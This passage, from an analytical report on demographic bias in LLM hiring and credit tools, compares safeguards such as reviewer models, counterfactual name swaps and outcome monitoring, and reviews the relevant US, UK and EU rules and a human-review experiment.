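A reviewer that checks one decision at a time is also limited in much the same way as a filter. It might catch a decision that contradicts the CV, but not a rejection with plausible reasons, such as Todd Baker's rejection in Karvonen and Marks's test.

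The reviewer can also be biased. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), the reward model reacted to irrelevant demographic details, and training with it increased bias in the main model. Removing names from a case before the reviewer receives it would reduce this risk.

A reviewer adds at least one model request per case and makes applicants or recruiters wait longer. The UK government's *LLM Bias* guidance rates the computing cost and delay of using several models as high. It also rates the bias reduction as high, but the Aalborg result does not support that rating for this kind of reviewer.

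### Re-running a case with a different name

A counterfactual re-run applies the paired test to live decisions. The firm's software changes the name or another demographic detail on each real CV, submits it again and compares the decisions. If the model rejects a CV under the name Fatima but accepts it under the name Emily, the software can send the case to a recruiter.

The cost depends on how many groups the firm checks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an audit of medical answers, ran each question seven times, once without demographic details and once for each of six combinations of race and sex. Six extra runs for each of 10,000 CVs would add 60,000 requests. At 1,500 input tokens per request and the Claude Opus 5.5 price of $4 per million, the input would cost $360 a year. If the model also wrote 500 tokens of reasoning each time, that would add $600.

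Noise is a bigger problem than cost. If the decision differs by chance in 18 per cent of pairs, one swap per CV would send 1,800 of the 10,000 applicants to a recruiter, even if the model had no bias. The firm can reduce these false alarms by running each version several times, but this multiplies the number of requests.

The firm also needs a rule for cases where the answers differ. Accepting an applicant whenever any version succeeds would raise the overall acceptance rate, and applicants whose results vary most between runs would benefit most. The firm can avoid this by averaging each applicant's scores over the same set of names. Emily and Fatima would then receive the same average for the same CV, apart from noise. But deleting the name would have the same effect with a single request, so re-runs are more useful for details that the firm can't delete.

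Swapping a name leaves other clues to a person's demographic group unchanged. If the model penalises Fatima's CV for mentioning a mosque's youth club, it may reject the CV under either name, and the check will find no difference. In medicine, it can also be correct for the answer to change, because a patient's sex may affect the likely diagnosis.

### Monitoring outcomes by group

In outcome monitoring, the firm records what share of real applicants from each group the tool recommends for interview, and investigates if the shares differ too much. Unlike a re-run, this can reveal the effects of proxies, filters and the recruiters' own choices, provided the firm records each stage separately.

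The check needs many applicants to detect a small gap. If two groups have n₁ and n₂ applicants and interview rates of p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Suppose 2,000 of the firm's 10,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and about 30 per cent of each group get an interview. Over a full year, the standard error of the gap in interview rates is 1.1 percentage points, so the detection floor is 3.2 points. For a single month, the floor is 11 points. Most racial gaps in recent hiring audits are smaller than two points, so even a year of monitoring could easily miss them. A paired test is more sensitive because the two applications in each pair have the same qualifications.

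A gap in real outcomes may also have a cause other than bias, such as fewer women than men holding forklift licences, and could then trigger an alarm every month. The firm can limit the comparison to licence holders, but with smaller groups, a gap must be even larger to be detected. A difference in qualifications can also hide a bias in the opposite direction.

This takes little computing power, but the firm needs to know each applicant's group. Many applicants will not state it, and guessing from names misclassifies some people, which usually makes a real gap look smaller. The firm also has to store this information separately so that the screening model never receives it.

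The UK guidance recommends control charts, which show whether a figure has moved outside its normal range, with alerts for large changes. For critical systems, it also recommends automatic rollback to the last version known to be fair. In a chart based only on past results, a gap that was there from the start would fall within the normal range, so the firm needs a paired test before launch. The firm can roll back to a prompt it has saved, but not to a model the provider has retired.

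## What do laws and official guidance ask of those who rely on these measures?

Most of these rules require an employer or lender to have an audit, a notice or a human reviewer, but few require evidence that a safeguard reduces bias. The EU's AI Act requires the most testing, but EU institutions agreed in May 2026 to delay it. Several rules rely on human review, yet in an experiment with 528 people, reviewers largely followed biased recommendations.

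### What the UK government recommends

*AI Insights*, guidance that the UK government updated in March 2026, is not legally binding. It sorts applications into four risk levels. A tool that influences decisions about jobs, loans or medical triage is rated "high", or "critical" if it also handles a subject on which models often produce stereotypes, such as age. The logistics firm's tool could count as critical, because a CV usually reveals the applicant's approximate age.

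The table shows the main items at each level. Higher levels also include the measures from the levels below.

| Risk level | Measures | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic guidance in the system prompt, content policies | Bias check before launch, user feedback |
| Medium | Fuller instructions with examples, output filter, human review of edge cases | Stereotype benchmarks, monthly automated tests |
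| High | Fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning, a person involved in decisions, counterfactual tests | Tests for the specific field, continuous monitoring, compliance audit |
| Critical | Reinforcement learning, mandatory human approval, an appeal process | Adversarial testing, automatic rollback, monthly external audit |

The guidance recommends measuring bias before and after applying each safeguard, and blocking any release that exceeds a set limit. Each organisation chooses its own limit, as long as it records its reasons and who approved them. A firm could therefore pass by setting a generous limit.

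The guidance gives little evidence that the measures work. It says anti-bias instructions "can significantly reduce stereotypical outputs" and rates the effect of prompt changes as moderate, but cites no study for either claim. A single rating is also hard to reconcile with experiments in which the same instruction helped one model and made another worse.

The medium-level tests would miss many of the gaps that matter to an applicant. They include BBQ, a set of questions that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes, and a count of male- and female-associated words. Neither compares decisions about two people. Counterfactual testing, which includes paired tests, appears only at the high level.

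Some of the advice is also impractical for deployers who can't access the model's weights. The table in the guidance requires fine-tuning at the high level, although the text reserves changes to the model for critical applications.

### Which binding rules apply, and when

The table covers six sets of binding rules, as they stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Main duties | Must anyone show that a safeguard works? |
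|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force | Yearly bias audit, public summary, notice to candidates | No |
| California, employment regulations | In force since October 2025 | No discrimination through automated tools | No, but testing counts as evidence in a lawsuit |
| California, privacy regulations | Apply from 1 January 2027 | Notice, and an opt-out or human appeal | Only to use an exemption for hiring |
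| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Notice, explanation, human review on request | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Delay agreed in May 2026 | Testing by providers, oversight and monitoring by deployers | Partly, through the provider's tests |
| US Regulation B, on credit | In force | Specific reasons for a refusal | No |

### New York City's audit

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that makes hiring or promotion decisions or substantially assists with them. According to the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people, or how highly it scores them, by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these.

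The law does not require employers to act on the audit's results. An employer could publish an audit showing that women get half as many interviews as men and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

When the tool is a language model, the audit may not describe the employer's own system. An employer using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit of other employers' data, even if those employers hire for different jobs. They may also have written different system prompts, and changing the prompt can create or remove a demographic gap. The guide doesn't mention any need for a new audit if the vendor changes the model during the year.

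Whether a model scores CVs separately or ranks them can matter as much as the prompt. In *Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias in LLM-Based Resume Evaluation*, Bamgbelu, Teleki and colleagues gave four models identical CVs under names suggesting Black and White men and women. When the models scored the CVs separately, all differences were below one point out of 100. When they ranked the CVs, those with names suggesting White women came first 40 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 25 per cent. An audit of the separate scores would have missed this. Of eight prompt styles, asking for a "blind evaluation" produced the smallest gaps but did not remove them.

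*Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the required audits cover only race and gender. They would therefore miss the penalty for disabled candidates that Wang and colleagues found in post-trained models.

#### The comptroller's findings

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent never reached the department.

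The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department also had a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But stricter enforcement of this law would mainly produce more complete audits and notices. The department passes complaints about discrimination itself to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

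### How a selection-rate audit differs from a paired test

New York's method compares the outcomes of real applicants:

selection rate = people selected / people who applied

impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most selected group

An impact ratio of 1 means that a group does as well as the most successful group. The ratio does not account for qualifications, whereas a paired test holds them constant, so a tool can pass one check and fail the other.

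Suppose two firms each receive applications from 1,000 women and 1,000 men for jobs that require a forklift licence. One firm uses Tool A, which invites every licensed man but rejects one in five licensed women because of their names. The other uses Tool B, which ignores names and invites every licence holder. For the paired test, each firm submits all 2,000 CVs to its tool twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's.

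| Result | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a licence | 500 | 200 |
| Men with a licence | 400 | 400 |
| Women invited | 400 | 200 |
| Men invited | 400 | 400 |
| Impact ratio for women | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Paired test: invited under a woman's name | 36% | 30% |
| Paired test: invited under a man's name | 45% | 30% |
| Demographic gap | 9 points, in favour of men | 0 |

Tool A is biased against women, but it has a perfect impact ratio only because more of the women hold licences. Tool B treats identical CVs identically but invites half as many women as men. Only the audit would prompt the firm to ask whether the job needs a licence.

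The impact ratio is also insensitive to small gaps. US federal guidelines have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign since 1978, though New York's law sets no limit. If the most successful group gets interviews 30 per cent of the time, another group's rate must fall below 24 per cent to trigger that warning. A gap of two percentage points, which is larger than most racial gaps in recent hiring audits, would give a ratio of 0.93.

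When an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor can use test data. The city sets no requirements for such data, so the auditor could use paired CVs. The audit would then come much closer to testing how the tool responds to names.

### California's two sets of rules

California's employment regulations prohibit employers from discriminating through automated decision systems. They make anti-bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim or a defence against one, but do not require it. The quality, scope, date and results of the testing all matter, as does the employer's response to the results.

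An employer that only added "do not discriminate" to its prompt would have little evidence to offer a court. Running paired tests and fixing the gaps they revealed would put it in a stronger position, but finding a gap and ignoring it might make its position worse.

The second set of rules implements the state's privacy law. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, these rules cover companies above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, if they use automated tools to make significant decisions without human involvement. These companies must offer a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

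A company can avoid that duty if it uses the tool solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Because the exemption depends on how the tool performs, documenting a safeguard would not be enough. The company would need test results if someone challenged its use of the exemption.

### Colorado's change of approach

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have required users of AI systems to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026, and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement that focuses mainly on notice, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

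The new act covers tools that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and several other services. From 1 January 2027, deployers must tell people that they use such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain in plain language what part the tool played. That person can then correct factual errors and request a human review.

These rights do little to expose demographic bias. Fatima could correct a wrong employment date on her record but not the score the model gave her, because the right to correction, according to Zweifel-Keegan, excludes scores, predictions and opinions. She would also have no way of knowing that the same CV did better under Emily's name.

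The state's detailed rules were still in draft in October 2026. The attorney general's office said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around.

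### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act classifies most systems for recruitment, credit scoring and the dispatch of emergency services as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their data for bias and test the systems against measures and thresholds set in advance. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

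This comes closer to requiring proof that safeguards work than the American rules do. But the Act sets no maximum demographic gap, so, as with the UK guidance, much depends on the threshold the provider chooses.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay them. The European Commission had proposed that the duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring start no later than December 2027.

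### Reasons for refusing credit

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

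A lender that gave applicants the reason "Other", which models in the mortgage audit often chose for minority areas, would not meet the requirement to give a specific reason. A specific and plausible reason could still fail the requirement to give the actual reason, because the reason a model writes may not be what determined its decision. The lender needs to check whether changing the stated factor, such as the applicant's debt, would change the model's decision.

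### Who is liable for a configured model?

In New York City, a vendor may arrange a bias audit of its own tool, but the employer is responsible for making sure that a valid audit exists.

In the EU, a logistics firm that configured a general-purpose model to screen CVs could become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to do the testing required of providers itself.

Colorado divides liability according to fault. In a discrimination case under state law, the developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. A firm that rewrote the vendor's prompt for a purpose the vendor had ruled out could therefore be solely liable. But fault may be hard to establish, because often neither company can see the whole prompt.

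Contracts offer limited protection because the Colorado act voids clauses that indemnify a company for its own discriminatory acts involving these tools (Holland & Knight, 2026). The logistics firm, for example, could not make its vendor pay for discrimination that the firm's own instructions had caused.

### Gaps that favour a disadvantaged group

US employment law protects people of every race and both sexes. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of proof. A hiring tool that rejects White applicants because of their names therefore raises the same legal problem as one that rejects Black applicants. This matters because most racial gaps in recent hiring audits favour Black applicants.

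New York's impact ratio compares each group with the one the tool selects most often, so it can show a disadvantage for any group. If a tool selects Black applicants most often, the audit compares white applicants and every other group with them.

The Civil Rights Act also limits how employers can correct a gap in scores between groups, because it prohibits them from adjusting employment test scores on the basis of race or sex. If that rule covers a model's CV scores, a firm could not add two points to every Black applicant's score to cancel a two-point penalty. Removing names or telling the model to ignore them carries less legal risk, because both methods keep the same scoring rule for every group.

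Some laws make exceptions. In Great Britain, the Equality Act generally allows employers to treat disabled people more favourably than non-disabled people. Colorado's abandoned 2024 law exempted systems used solely to widen an applicant pool in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Widening the pool brings in more applicants but doesn't change how the employer chooses between them.

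### Does human review correct a biased model?

Under some rules, adding a human reviewer can remove other duties. New York City's law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a person's judgement. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes NYC’s AI Bias Audit Law* explains that the law does not cover employers whose managers play the main role in the decision.

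California's privacy rules set a stricter test. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Colorado's act is harder to avoid because it also covers tools that guide or assist a decision, as long as their influence is more than trivial.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct biased recommendations. In each task, participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was unqualified and was included to identify participants who were not paying attention. All the candidates had men's names, and the qualified ones had similar work histories.

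Each participant completed one task without recommendations and three with them. The researchers simulated the recommendations to control their bias. Some favoured neither group, some always favoured one, and some showed a moderate bias based on how three real models had ranked CVs. The analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 tasks across 16 jobs, half high-status and half low-status.

The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates.

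| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Favoured White candidates about three times in four | 75% | 70% |
| Always favoured White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Favoured non-White candidates about three times in four | 25% | 23% |
| Always favoured non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants copied the moderate bias almost exactly. They resisted slightly when the recommendations always favoured one group, but still followed them most of the time.

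Participants who rated the model's advice as poor were also influenced by it. For high-status jobs, when the model recommended only non-White candidates, these participants were 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than when they had no advice. Hiring experience and familiarity with AI made no detectable difference.

#### Did the bias test help?

As an intervention, the researchers also had half the participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates, while the other half took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people associate racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use similar tests in bias training.

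Taking the test first made participants about 13 points more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The researchers found no significant change in how people responded to the recommendations. The test may have made participants think about stereotypes without making them less dependent on the model.

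#### What this means for human review

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop do not solve the problem. The study participants could read every CV and were free to ignore the model, which is much of what California's test requires.

However, the experiment was a hard test for reviewers because the qualified candidates were about equally good. Participants lost nothing by following the model, and no single recommendation was clearly wrong. Recruiters with more time might catch a model that prefers a clearly weaker candidate, but the experiment did not test this because the model never recommended the unqualified candidate.

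A reviewer who handles one complaint at a time, as Colorado's act allows, would find it even harder to spot a pattern across applicants. A firm can look for such a pattern by having some recruiters judge a random sample of CVs without the model's recommendations, then comparing their choices with those of recruiters who saw the recommendations. Wilson and colleagues always showed the advice alongside the CVs, so their experiment did not test whether reviewers who decide before seeing the advice would then resist it.
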